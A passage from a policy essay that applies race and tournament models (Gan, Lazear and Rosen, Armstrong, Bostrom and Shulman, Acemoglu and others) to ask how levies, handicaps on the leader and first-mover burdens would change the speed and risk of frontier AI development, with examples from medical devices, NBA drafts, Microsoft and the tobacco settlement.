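Gan does not study a levy, but his formula shows how one would change the hurdle. If the government takes half the prize from whichever developer wins it, Π falls from 3*B* to 1.5*B*, so Π/(Π + 3*B*) falls from one-half to one-third, and the hurdle falls from 8.25% to 5.75% a month. None of Gan's runs has exactly this hurdle, but his run at 5% gives a takeoff of 28 months and a risk of 53%, and his run at about 6.8% gives 22 months and 66%. The results under the levy should lie between these.

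The table compares this levy with other charges. The hurdles are new calculations from Gan's formula, and the risks come from his runs with the same or similar hurdles.

| Charge | Hurdle, % a month | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 8.25 | 75% |
| **Half the prize goes to the government** | 5.75 | 53% to 66% |
| **Half the prize goes to the two losers** | 2.6 | about a third |
| **Every developer loses half of all it earns** | 8.25 | 75% |
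| **Every developer loses half of *B*, but the winner keeps the prize** | 10.75 | 81% |

A charge that takes the same fraction from winners and losers has no effect on speed, because it leaves their relative positions unchanged. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House accord not to slow the race. A charge that falls mainly on followers speeds the race up. Giving the money to the losers slows the race far more than giving it to the government, because it makes losing less painful as well as making winning less attractive.

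A licensing rule could have a similar effect without any payment. If the first developer to arrive had to wait for half the length of its lead, a two-month lead would count as one month, and the contest would be roughly half as decisive. The hurdle would then be about 4.5%, lower than with a levy of half the prize.

The most extreme burden on leading would be a duty to publish every capability finding immediately. In Gan's model, this makes it impossible to get ahead. Each developer's research then moves everyone forward, so each also takes into account all the danger it adds. Developers therefore slow to the pace of the common rule without being told to. Gan notes that real publication would fall short of this because developers would release findings late, keep some research private, and help foreign rivals as much as domestic ones.

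A race with more developers needs a heavier levy to slow it. With four developers, the hurdle rises to 10.6%, and all of them put as much compute into research as they can. A levy would change nothing if the hurdle stayed above the level at which developers reach that limit. The government would have to take more than a third of the prize just to slow four developers to the pace of three.

### If only one developer slows down

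The levy lowers the hurdle for all three developers because any of them might win the prize and have to pay. A burden that stays with one firm is closer to what Gan calls unilateral restraint, in which one developer limits its research and the others respond as they like.

| Restrained developer's research | Rivals' research | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all followed the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
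| **0.06%** | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| **5%** | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| **10%** | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Even when one developer almost stops, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls by 18 points, about 27% of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it applied to everyone. Part of this reduction comes from the restrained developer's own models adding less risk, rather than from its rivals slowing down.

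Gan shows that when one of three developers slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times *B*, but speed up if it is worth less. In his baseline, the prize is worth exactly three times *B*. A levy that halved the prize would slow all three developers, but it would also put the prize below that threshold, making each developer less inclined to match a small voluntary slowdown by another.

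Developers would expect to inherit a burden imposed by a cap on risk, but not one imposed by an investigation into one company's past accidents.

### Penalties that come late or not at all

A fine that is due only after a catastrophe has no effect in Gan's model, because the catastrophe has already destroyed everything the developer could lose. To have an effect, a regime has to collect money from a successful winner, for smaller accidents, or through a deposit paid in advance.

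The burden also has to be large. If the European Union's maximum fine of 3% of turnover took 3% of the prize, the hurdle would fall only from 8.25% to about 8.14%, though turnover isn't the same as the prize. New York's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation would have no noticeable effect.

Critics may object that developers racing for their survival give little weight to a levy due years later. At Gan's discount rate of 3% a year, the delay alone weakens the levy only slightly, since a payment due in five years still counts for 86% of its amount. Doubt about whether the government will collect weakens it more. If developers also see only a 50% chance of collection, a levy of half the prize has the same effect as an immediate and certain levy of about 22%, and the hurdle falls only to 7.3%.

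Impatient developers are a harder case. A developer with a discount rate of 20% a year values a payment due in five years at only 40% of its amount. Impatience also makes early arrival more valuable in itself, and *Nr* rises from 0.75% to 5% a month. A distant penalty would have the least effect on the developers most inclined to race. Escrow, or a review that begins as soon as the model is ready, avoids much of this problem because the developer bears the burden before it has won anything.

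### Developers that want more than money

The leading developers may also race for influence over the technology, for scientific credit, or because each trusts itself more than its rivals (the source of Tan's saviour premium). A levy on profits doesn't weaken these motives. If money is only half of the winner's gain in Gan's model, a levy on half of the money takes only a quarter of the prize, and the hurdle falls to 7.2% instead of 5.75%.

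A developer that mainly wants to keep others from winning can be especially hard to slow. Vickers analyses a race in which one firm aims to stop its rival, and finds that this aim gives the firm a strategic advantage. He had in mind a monopolist protecting its market, but a developer that believes its rival's AI would be disastrous is in a similar position. It may gladly pay a levy as the price of safety.

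Delay can influence such a developer even when a fine can't. A company that wants to set the standards for advanced AI, or to get there before a rival it distrusts, loses some of what it wants each month its model waits for approval. Under Gan's formula, if waiting cancels half of a head start, it halves the attraction of arriving early, whether the developer hopes to get rich or to keep someone worse from winning.

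## When handicapping the leader makes the race faster

A levy on the winner slows every developer because any of them might have to pay it. A handicap on the developer that is ahead can instead speed up the race. It gives the follower a better chance of winning and the leader a closer rival, so both may try harder. Horse-racing officials make favourites carry extra weight partly because a close race is more exciting. Economists study such effects in tournament theory, which deals with contests where the reward depends on rank.

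### Pay by rank

A vice-president's salary may triple on the day she becomes president of the company, even though her skills have not tripled. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, explained the president's salary as a prize that motivates everyone who might win it, long before anyone is promoted.

In their model, two workers each decide how much to invest in their skills, and luck then adds to or subtracts from what they produce. The one who produces more gets *W*₁ and the other gets *W*₂. Each worker keeps investing until the cost of one more unit of average output equals:

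(*W*₁ − *W*₂) × *g*(*d*)

Here *d* is the gap between the two workers' average output, and *g*(*d*) is how much one more unit of output raises a worker's chance of winning. Raising both prizes by the same amount has no effect, because only the difference between them matters. If small strokes of luck are more common than large ones, an extra unit of output is most likely to decide the result when the workers' average outputs are equal.

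Suppose the winner's prize is 100 more than the loser's. In a close contest, one more unit of output might raise a worker's chance of winning by two percentage points, which is worth 2 to the worker. In a lopsided contest, it might raise the chance by only one point, which is worth 1. A handicap that makes the lopsided contest close therefore doubles the reward for extra effort. To avoid inducing that effort, an employer would have to halve the difference between the prizes.

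Lazear and Rosen found the same relationship when they worked out how to handicap a worker known to be better. The closer the handicap brings the two workers, the smaller the difference in prizes the employer needs to motivate them. A government that levels an AI race without shrinking the prize would therefore get more effort from the competitors. The *levelling effect* is this rise in competitors' effort when a handicap on the stronger one makes the contest closer.

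### A contest between two developers

Suppose a leader and a follower compete for a prize of 100. The leader's spending counts *a* times as much as the follower's, perhaps because its better models speed up its research. If the leader spends *x* and the follower spends *y*, the leader wins with probability *ax* / (*ax* + *y*). Each developer spends until one more unit of money raises its expected winnings by exactly one unit, which gives two conditions:

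Leader: 100*ay* / (*ax* + *y*)² = 1

Follower: 100*ax* / (*ax* + *y*)² = 1

Both can be true only if *x* and *y* are equal, so the two developers spend the same amount even though one is stronger. That amount is 100*a* / (1 + *a*)². Each spends 16 if the leader's spending counts four times as much as the other developer's, and 25 if a handicap removes that advantage.

*Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* explains why both sides try less hard when a contest is unequal. The stronger contestant can have the same chance of winning with less effort, and the weaker one's effort does little to improve its chances.

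The table includes several other rules. Combined progress is the sum of the two developers' spending, each multiplied by that developer's advantage.

| Rule | Leader spends | Follower spends | Leader's chance of winning | Combined progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No rule** | 16 | 16 | 80% | 80 |
| **Handicap removes the leader's advantage** | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50 |
| **Any winner pays 40** | 9.6 | 9.6 | 80% | 48 |
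| **Only the present leader would pay 40** | 12.5 | 20.8 | 71% | 71 |
| **Handicap, and any winner pays 36** | 16 | 16 | 50% | 32 |
| **Follower gets the same advantage as the leader** | 25 | 25 | 50% | 200 |

A *charge on winning* makes the prize smaller for both developers. A charge of 40 reduces the prize by 40%, so both cut their spending by 40% and the odds stay the same.

A *brake on the leader's progress* makes the contest closer without changing the prize, so total spending rises from 32 to 50. To bring spending back to 32, the government would also have to charge any winner 36.

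A *charge on one named firm* makes the prize worth 60 to the current leader and 100 to the follower. The leader cuts its spending by about a fifth, but the follower spends 30% more, so total spending rises slightly, to 33.2.

Real rules often both slow the leader and reduce the value of being ahead. A review that only the leader must undergo mainly slows it, but also delays its income, which makes leading less valuable. In Gan's model the developers start level, so there is no gap to close, and only the reduced reward for arriving early affects their speed.

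### Spending more without arriving sooner

The handicap in the table raises spending by more than half, yet combined progress falls from 80 to 50 because each dollar the leader spends now produces less progress. If progress determines the chance that somebody succeeds in a given month, as in Loury's patent race, the average wait becomes 60% longer. In this contest, this kind of handicap never brings the technology sooner, whatever its size.

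If the follower instead receives the leader's advantage, for example through an order to share existing technology, the contest becomes equally close but combined progress rises to 200, and the technology arrives two and a half times as fast. Such an order therefore has the opposite effect to the duty to publish future research in Gan's model.

So a handicap can make developers compete harder while making the technology arrive later. This is a good trade if the main danger is the technology arriving before society is ready. It looks worse if the danger comes from corner-cutting, because both developers put more effort into winning, and the lagging developer now wins half the time instead of a fifth. Frontier developers may also have little spare computing power, in which case the extra effort has to come out of something else, possibly safety research.

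The effect of charging only the leader depends on how far ahead it is. A small charge raises total spending only if the leader's money counts more than three times as much as the follower's. If it counts twice as much, a charge of 40 lowers total spending from 44.4 to 39.7, although the follower spends a little more than before. Even if it counts four times as much, a charge above about 71 lowers total spending in this example. If American developers are only a few months apart, a charge on one of them may well reduce total spending, but it would still help its rivals to win.

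The contest also has only one round, so a brake can't pass to a follower that takes the lead. In a longer race, a role-based brake should lead to less extra effort than the table shows, and an identity-based brake should lead to more.

### Golfers, sprinters and the limits of the theory

The levelling effect is less certain than the algebra makes it look. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, argue that the effect has no robust theoretical basis, at least in single-round contests. They compare several common models and find that inequality reduces total effort in some and raises it in others. The contest in the worked example belongs to a small family in which the stronger and weaker contestants always reduce their effort together.

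In another of the paper's examples, the leader has a head start instead of an advantage that multiplies its spending. With a prize of 100, each developer aims for a total of 25 units of progress. A leader with a head start of 10 spends 15, and its rival spends 25. If a rule removes the head start, the leader spends another 10 to replace it, while the rival still spends 25. The whole effect of levelling the race would then come from the leader's extra spending.

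The developers may also differ in how much they value winning. Suppose they are equally capable, but the leader values victory at 100 and the follower at 60. Together they spend 37.5. If the government charges the leader 40 for winning, the contest becomes even, but total spending falls to 30. Making the contest closer by taking away part of the prize can therefore reduce total spending.

The evidence from sport is mixed too. The survey *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests* (Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee, 2023) describes research in which professional golfers performed worse when Tiger Woods was playing, and amateur golfers performed better when handicaps made their contests more even. Drugov and Ryvkin add a similar finding for chess but cite studies in which strong competitors improved their rivals' performance in sprinting, athletics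 and swimming.

Laboratory results also conflict. In one experiment in the survey, two players of unequal ability put in more total effort than equal players did, mostly because the weaker player tried harder instead of giving up. In another, unequal budgets reduced total effort, but unequal prizes made no clear difference. A developer years behind the leader, like a golfer facing Tiger Woods, has little chance of winning the top prize, but the developer can raise more capital or buy more processors. The safest conclusion is that slowing the leader might make its rivals try harder, but nobody can predict by how much.

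### A lead as time for safety

A second objection to handicapping the leader is that a lead gives it time to be careful. A company six months ahead can spend three months testing its model and still finish first. On this view, a handicap that cuts the lead to, say, two weeks takes away time the company needs for safety work.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalizes this idea in a model where several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster.

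Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team will stay behind as long as overtaking is worth no more than that, so the leader can afford a safety level of:

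*s* = Δ / *e*

The leader takes complete precautions if its lead is at least as large as the enmity, *e*. If *e* is 1, a lead of 0.6 gives a 60% chance of success, and a brake that halves the lead also halves that chance.

A penalty for winning has the opposite effect in this model. Armstrong and colleagues don't include one, but it is easy to add. If a successful winner loses a share *t* of its payoff, overtaking becomes less attractive and the leader's safety rises to Δ(1 − *t*) / (*e* − *t*), provided *t* is smaller than *e*. The table shows the risk of disaster with an enmity of 0.5.

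| | Lead of 0.3 | Lead of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| **No charge** | 40% | 70% |
| **Any winner pays a fifth of its payoff** | 20% | 60% |

With a lead of 0.3, the charge halves the risk. But if a brake also halves the lead, the risk is 60%, which is higher than before the government acted. If enmity is 1, the charge doesn't help at all, because a team that considers a rival's victory a catastrophe will compete for even a heavily taxed prize.

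More teams usually increase the danger, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Information can also increase the danger. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the risk with two teams falls to 50%. A regulator who inspects the leader may therefore reduce the risk by keeping the results from its rivals, although Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can prevent teams from building trust.

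The lead is so valuable in the model because teams trade speed for safety at a fixed rate. In practice, some precautions take little time, and others make a product better as well as safer. But whatever the exact formula, a company that expects a rival to overtake it next week has less time for a long test than one that expects to be overtaken next year.

### More firms and less safety

A handicap may also change how many firms stay in the race. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which reduces the chance of doom. If the same industry resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

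In the model, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for each firm only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though the expected value is negative. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that they do so because a catastrophe hurts firms that stay out too, which is also the reason behind Tan's "suicide region." In this model, though, the number of competitors can push firms into that region.

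The critical number also affects what happens when a government limits resources such as computing power. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each can do more safety work, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore delay AGI and still make it riskier if only a few firms were competing.

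Handicapping the leader could have the same effect as adding firms if it kept a company that was about to quit in the race. The size of this effect depends on how many followers are close to quitting. With the leading companies a few months apart, the more immediate danger is that existing competitors will invest more in speed.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes make the whole race safer by credibly committing to move more slowly, because its competitors then slow down too. The worked contest suggests this may fail when the firm is far ahead. If the leader with the fourfold advantage cut its spending from 16 to 12, its rival would do best to raise its own from 16 to about 21, since it would now have a real chance of winning. If two equal developers were each spending 25 and one cut back to 20, the other's best response would be to cut back only to 24.7.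 Slowing the leader is therefore most likely to make its rival speed up when the leader has a large advantage, and even between equals the rival may barely slow down.

### An experiment on falling behind

If people take more risks when they are behind, a large lead could make a follower reckless even while it lets the leader relax. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) offers some evidence. In its online experiment, pairs of participants played rival companies that developed a technology over several rounds.

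In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also paid more in every round. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose safe and 2 units if both chose unsafe. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the other 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and every round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

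Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. This resembles a liability that a winner pays if it chose unsafe development.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. They had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but participants chose unsafe development 56% of the time in both groups. In a 10% group, which the researchers added later, participants chose it 64% of the time, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. People's general taste for risk didn't predict their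 choices.

The clearest result was that participants imitated their opponents. After an opponent chose unsafe development, the odds that a participant would do the same in the next round roughly doubled. This pattern appeared in every version of the analysis that included the opponent's last choice.

The result about falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one version of the analysis, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%, but only after a round in which both players had chosen safe development. That would lower the rate of unsafe choices from its average of 58% to about 51%. The result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and the *p*-value rose to 0.113 when the researchers left out each participant's first choice.

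A simpler version that didn't separate these situations gave the opposite estimate, with players who were ahead taking slightly more risk. The more detailed estimates also suggest that, among players who had just made an unsafe choice, being ahead was associated with more risk-taking. Winners chose unsafe development more often than losers, which is unsurprising because it was faster.

Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that handicapping the leader would make a race less safe. Closing the gap would improve the follower's position and worsen the leader's. If each step in position changes behaviour by the same amount, the follower should become more careful by about as much as the leader becomes less careful.

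The experiment also differs from an AI race in that nobody could harm a bystander or cause a shared disaster, and it had no rule that slowed the leader down. The researchers looked for the effects of position and imitation only after their original predictions had failed, and they did not assign the leads at random, so they can't show that a lead caused anything. A company with a board, regulators and billions of dollars at stake may react differently from a volunteer playing for £2. The finding about imitation is the better guide because most models of AI races also predict that competitors will copy a rival's shortcuts.

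### What leaders do with the time

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams use their whole lead for safety because they have nothing else to do with it. A real company could instead use that time to make money, win more customers or get further ahead. In the worked contest, a leader with a fourfold advantage spends 9 less than it would against an equal rival, but it has no particular reason to spend the difference on safety.

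A developer also has to race to gain its lead, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. Much of that research measures how dangerous a model is, which helps only if the developer can stop if the results are bad, and competition makes stopping harder. A developer could therefore reach the most dangerous stage with a good lead but too little knowledge to use it well.

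*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) doubts that frontier companies spend enough on preventing catastrophes. It accepts that competition encourages them to prevent many ordinary accidents, because customers want products that work, but argues that they neglect research into rare and extreme dangers. It cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

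Those reports are compatible with both views of a lead. A longer lead would help if a company rushes its tests because a rival is close behind, but it would change nothing if the company rushes because it cares little about unlikely disasters. Anthropic's recent training delay suggests that a company near the front will sometimes give up time for safety, but one delay is not much evidence about what such a company would do with a year's lead.

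The effect of shrinking a developer's lead also depends on whether the lost time goes to safety. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and would voluntarily spend a third of its lead, or two months, on safety. If a cut in its computing power delays it by three months, it has a three-month lead and does only one month of safety work. If the government instead requires three months of safety tests, the remaining lead is the same, but the developer does four months of safety work, three required and one voluntary.

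By this calculation, even a leader that would have spent all six months on safety loses nothing if the required tests are as useful as the work it would have chosen. But three months waiting for an understaffed agency to start its review would use up just as much of the lead, and make the model safer only if the company kept working on it in the meantime.

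## Staying behind on purpose, and who leads instead

A developer can also respond to a burden on the leader with strategic trailing, which means choosing to stay in second place to avoid that burden. Most followers are instead behind because they have fewer chips, fewer researchers or worse ideas, and they would take the lead if they could. A strategic trailer could afford to take the lead, and would do so if the burden disappeared.

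Outsiders can't easily tell a company that stays behind to avoid the leader's burden from one that is slow for other reasons, because both release models a few months after the leader. If a government removes the burden, only the first will speed up. A company that withholds a finished model until a rival has released a similar one is behind only in public releases, so a rule that covers internal models will still burden it.

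### When second place pays better

Let *V* be the total value of the technology to the leader and the follower, *s* the follower's share of it, and *C* a cost that only the first mover bears. The leader gets (1 − *s*)*V* − *C* and the follower gets *sV*, so second place pays better when:

*C* > (1 − 2*s*)*V*

The right-hand side is the prize. The table shows how large the burden has to be when *V* is 100.

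| Follower's share | Leader gets, before the burden | Follower gets | Break-even burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| **35%** | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| **45%** | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| **50%** | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Developers are likely to trail on purpose where capabilities spread fast, and unlikely to where the winner takes nearly everything. A small burden on the leader affects this choice only if the leader and follower would split the market's value almost evenly. If a fine cost the leader 3% of the total value, second place would pay better only if the follower kept more than 48.5% of that total.

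*C* includes only what the follower avoids. If the leader pays 40 for a licence and the follower later pays 25 for the same licence, *C* is 15.

Two other things make trailing less attractive than the table suggests. A developer that aims for second place may end up third. If it has a 70% chance of coming second and otherwise gets nothing, a 35% share is worth only 24.5, and the break-even burden rises from 30 to 40.5. A developer may also dread its rival's victory. If it counts that victory as a loss of 20, the break-even burden with a 35% share rises from 30 to 50.

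### When everybody waits

The formula assumes that somebody else will lead, but if every developer aims for second place, there is nobody to follow. Economists call this a waiting game or a *war of attrition*, in which each contestant would rather go second and loses time waiting for the chance. Dasgupta (1988), in *Patents, Priority and Imitation or, the Economics of Races and Waiting Games*, examined such games alongside the more familiar patent races. Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, found that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult.

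The wait can be long even when the technology is clearly worth having. In the simplest model in *Experimentation, Patents, and Innovation* (Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar, 2008), two firms each have one promising project and can try it at any time. When one firm tries its project, both see the result. If the project succeeds, the other firm can copy it, and if it fails, the other firm tries its own.

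Suppose each project has a 50% chance of success, and a success is worth 100 to a firm that has it alone but 60 to each firm if both have it. A firm that goes first expects 30, because its rival will copy any success almost at once. A firm that waits expects 55, with 30 from copying and 25 from trying its own project if the first one fails.

The firms could settle into fixed roles, with one always going first, but each would rather go second. If neither agrees to go first, each waits for a random time. Waiting and moving must then be equally attractive, so each firm moves at a rate of *rF* / (*W* − *F*), where *r* is the interest rate, *F* is the payoff from going first and *W* is the payoff once the rival has gone. With an interest rate of 10% a year, each firm moves at a rate of 12% a year, and on average just over four years pass before either moves. Each firm's expected payoff is only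 30, compared with 50 if both had tried their projects at the same time.

Acemoglu and colleagues don't include a burden on the first mover, but it is easy to subtract one from *F*.

| Burden on whoever goes first | Average wait before somebody tries |
|---|---|
| **0** | 4.2 years |
| **10** | 8.8 years |
| **20** | 22.5 years |
| **30** | Nobody ever tries |

A modest burden doubles the wait, and a burden of 30 stops a worthwhile technology altogether. Acemoglu and colleagues regard the delay as a waste and recommend patents, which make the copier pay the innovator. For people who want the delay because it slows the AI race, such payments would be a mistake, since leading would become attractive again if followers had to pay the leader for every model they trained on its outputs.

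When there are more than two firms and some know more than others about their chances, waiting can also lead a firm with poor information to move before one with good information. In a related model by Wagner (2018), investors delay because they expect someone else might invest first, and the length of each investor's wait gives the others a hint about what it knows. If a leading AI company waits a long time, its rivals could therefore conclude that the next step is not worth taking.

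Whether identical firms race or wait depends largely on how much copying costs. In *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly* (2014), Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel find that firms race when copying is expensive and wait when it is cheap. They contrast vaccines, whose secrets often lie in a production process that rivals cannot work out from the product, with ordinary medicines, which rivals can copy cheaply when no patent protects them. In a later version, *Dynamic competition and intellectual property rights in a model of product development* (2019), they find that fast and unpredictable growth in demand also makes firms wait.

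AI is growing quickly and unpredictably, and followers can copy part of the leader's work by distillation. The model therefore predicts that developers will wait, but the leading ones are plainly racing. Copying is probably not cheap enough to make waiting worthwhile, since a follower still has to pay for its own chips. Some developers also have motives other than profit. The fact that they are racing suggests that today's burdens on the leader are far below the break-even point.

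### What pioneers pay in medical devices

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) finds that the first firm to enter a new medical device market in the United States spends 34% longer in regulatory approval than the firms that follow it. The difference is 7.2 months, which implies about 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for a follower. Stern puts the cost of this delay at upwards of 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

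The extra approval time had little to do with how novel the technology was, but approvals became faster once the regulator published objective guidelines. Much of the burden therefore seems to have come from uncertainty about what evidence the regulator would accept. An AI regulator that published its tests before the first application would probably remove much of the leader's disadvantage, whether or not it meant to.

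Small firms were less likely to be pioneers. The Smith School of Business' *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation*, which describes Stern's findings, reports that the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. These firms may have stayed behind on purpose, or they may have lacked the money to go first under any rules.

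The data also exclude the most extreme outcome, devices that no firm was willing to pioneer, because a device market exists only if some firm entered it first. The penalty is not universal. Stern notes that earlier studies of drugs found a regulatory advantage for early movers.

### Losing on purpose in basketball

Professional basketball provides clearer evidence that competitors will aim for a low rank when a low rank is rewarded. Each year, National Basketball Association (NBA) teams take turns choosing new players, and the league has usually given the weakest teams the best chance of choosing early. *Losing to win* (Taylor and Trogdon, 2002) compared three seasons with different rules for the order of choice. The results in the table come from Baylor University's *Are NBA Teams 'Losing to Win?'*, which described the study before it was published.

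| Season | How the league decided who chose first | Teams out of the playoffs, compared with playoff-bound teams |
|---|---|---|
| **1983–84** | A worse record gave an earlier choice | About 2.5 times as likely to lose |
| **1984–85** | A lottery with equal chances for all seven teams outside the playoffs | No significant difference |
| **1989–90** | A lottery that favoured the worst records | More than twice as likely to lose |

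The comparison controls for the quality of both teams and for home advantage, so the pattern isn't just bad teams losing. It appeared when losing was rewarded, disappeared when the reward was removed, and returned when the reward was restored. Schmidt (2024), in *On the Incentive Structure of Tournaments*, found a similar change in much later seasons. Teams competing for the best lottery position seemed to hold back in 2017–18 but not in 2018–19, after the league reduced the worst teams' chances of getting a better pick.

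These teams responded quickly to a reward for finishing low, but they could no longer win a title that year. They are more like an AI developer with no realistic hope of first place than one a few months behind the leader, which could still win. If a developer with no realistic hope of first place trails on purpose, the frontier moves as fast as before.

### Microsoft's "very tight second"

In April 2025 Microsoft described a strategy that almost matches the formula. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI business, told CNBC that there were advantages in building models "three or six months behind" the best. He said it was cheaper to let others reach the frontier first, and that Microsoft's strategy was "to really play a very tight second" because the models need so much capital.

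A year later Microsoft was trying to catch up. In June 2026, Suleyman announced seven models developed inside the company and said it was building a "superintelligence lab" (*Building a hill-climbing machine*, 2026). He told Semafor that Microsoft now matched the state of the art of a few months earlier (*Microsoft's AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played*). *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) describes a long-term mission of self-sufficiency under Ali Farhadi, who leads the company's Superintelligence team.

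The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *微软AI负责人* (2026) that Suleyman told staff in October that a new Microsoft model, MAI-Base-2, was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter of the computing power to train. OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, so Microsoft may still have been second or third. But Microsoft probably wouldn't have built a superintelligence lab if it were content to follow.

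Microsoft stayed behind in 2025 because of the cost of building models, not because of liability or regulation. Second place was also unusually good for Microsoft, because it could sell OpenAI's models to its cloud customers, use them in its own products, and profit from a stake in OpenAI that may be worth more than $100 billion. Its *s* was high because it gained when OpenAI did. As relations between the companies cooled, following OpenAI became less secure and Microsoft put more effort into its own models.

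That sequence fits the formula, but it has other possible explanations. Suleyman had already called self-sufficiency "mission-critical" for the long term in the April interview, so he may never have meant to trail for long. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI also restricted its independent pursuit of AGI until the two companies revised the terms in October 2025, so the company may have been making the best of that restriction rather than choosing to stay behind.

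### If only some developers hold back

If every contender stays behind on purpose, the frontier slows down, which is what supporters of a burden on the leader intend the rule to do. The danger comes when only some developers hold back.

Suppose that *V* is 100 and the follower's share is 35%, so a developer chooses to trail if it expects a burden above 30. A careful, wealthy developer expects to pay 40 if it leads. Its rival expects to pay only 10, because it is judgment-proof, is beyond the law's reach, or underestimates its own risk. The careful developer drops back and the rival takes the lead.

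The public may still gain from the delay. If safety research reduces danger as fast as in Gan's racing model, about eight months of extra delay makes up for a new leader twice as dangerous as the old one. A leader three times as dangerous would require about 13 months. This assumes that the new leader learns as much about safety in that time as the old one would have, which a careless developer may not.

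The kind of burden helps determine which developers fall behind. Stern's findings suggest that long reviews and deposits are hardest on firms that are short of money, so a rich developer is more likely to stay in front. Damages after an accident favour a poor developer, because it can't pay them in full. Someone who fears that a reckless start-up will take the lead should therefore prefer reviews and deposits to damages.

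The same worry has come up in digital health. *Stuck in translation* reports interviews in which some people argued that pharmaceutical companies' restraint had made innovation less responsible, because it left more of the field to start-ups with weaker procedures. One start-up's chief executive said other start-ups had recommended avoiding "regulatory-heavy pathways as much as possible". Participants also described firms that launched products without contacting a regulator first. These opinions describe a plausible way for careful firms to lose ground, but they are not measurements of market share.

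### The tobacco companies outside the deal

The American cigarette market shows what can happen when a burden falls on only some firms. In November 1998 the four largest manufacturers settled with 46 states over the medical costs of smoking. They agreed to restrict their marketing and to pay about $206 billion over 25 years. Each company's payments depended on how many cigarettes it sold, and the companies raised their prices to cover them.

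Small manufacturers that stayed out of the deal owed nothing under it and could charge less. Their share of the country's cigarette sales grew from less than 1% before the settlement to several percent within about five years.

The negotiators had foreseen the problem and attached a model law for the states to pass. It required every manufacturer either to join the settlement or to put money in escrow for each cigarette it sold. The deposit began at about 19 cents a pack in 1999 and rose to about 38 cents by 2007, before adjustment for inflation. The money would pay any judgment a state won against the company, and whatever remained would go back to the company after 25 years. The law's stated purpose was to stop manufacturers from making quick profits and then becoming judgment-proof before anyone could hold them liable.

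States had good reason to pass the escrow law. Companies in the deal could reduce their payments if they lost too much market share because of the deal, but not their payments to a state that had diligently enforced the law.

The first version had a loophole. A manufacturer could get back any deposit above the amount the state would have received if the manufacturer had joined the settlement. A company that sold all its cigarettes in a state entitled to 2% of the national payments could deposit $100 and recover $98. Small manufacturers could therefore concentrate their sales in a few states and keep most of their advantage. From about 2003, states amended their laws to close the loophole.

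An AI regulator can expect outsiders to search for gaps in the same way, though they would find it harder to take the lead because a frontier model needs enormous computing power, while a small company can make a cigarette much like a large company's. The remedy also has a limit that matters more for AI. The states could demand deposits because the outsiders had to sell cigarettes inside their borders, but a foreign developer that sells nothing in the United States has no American sales to tax. If it publishes its model's weights, Americans can still use the model.

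### How long American developers could hold back

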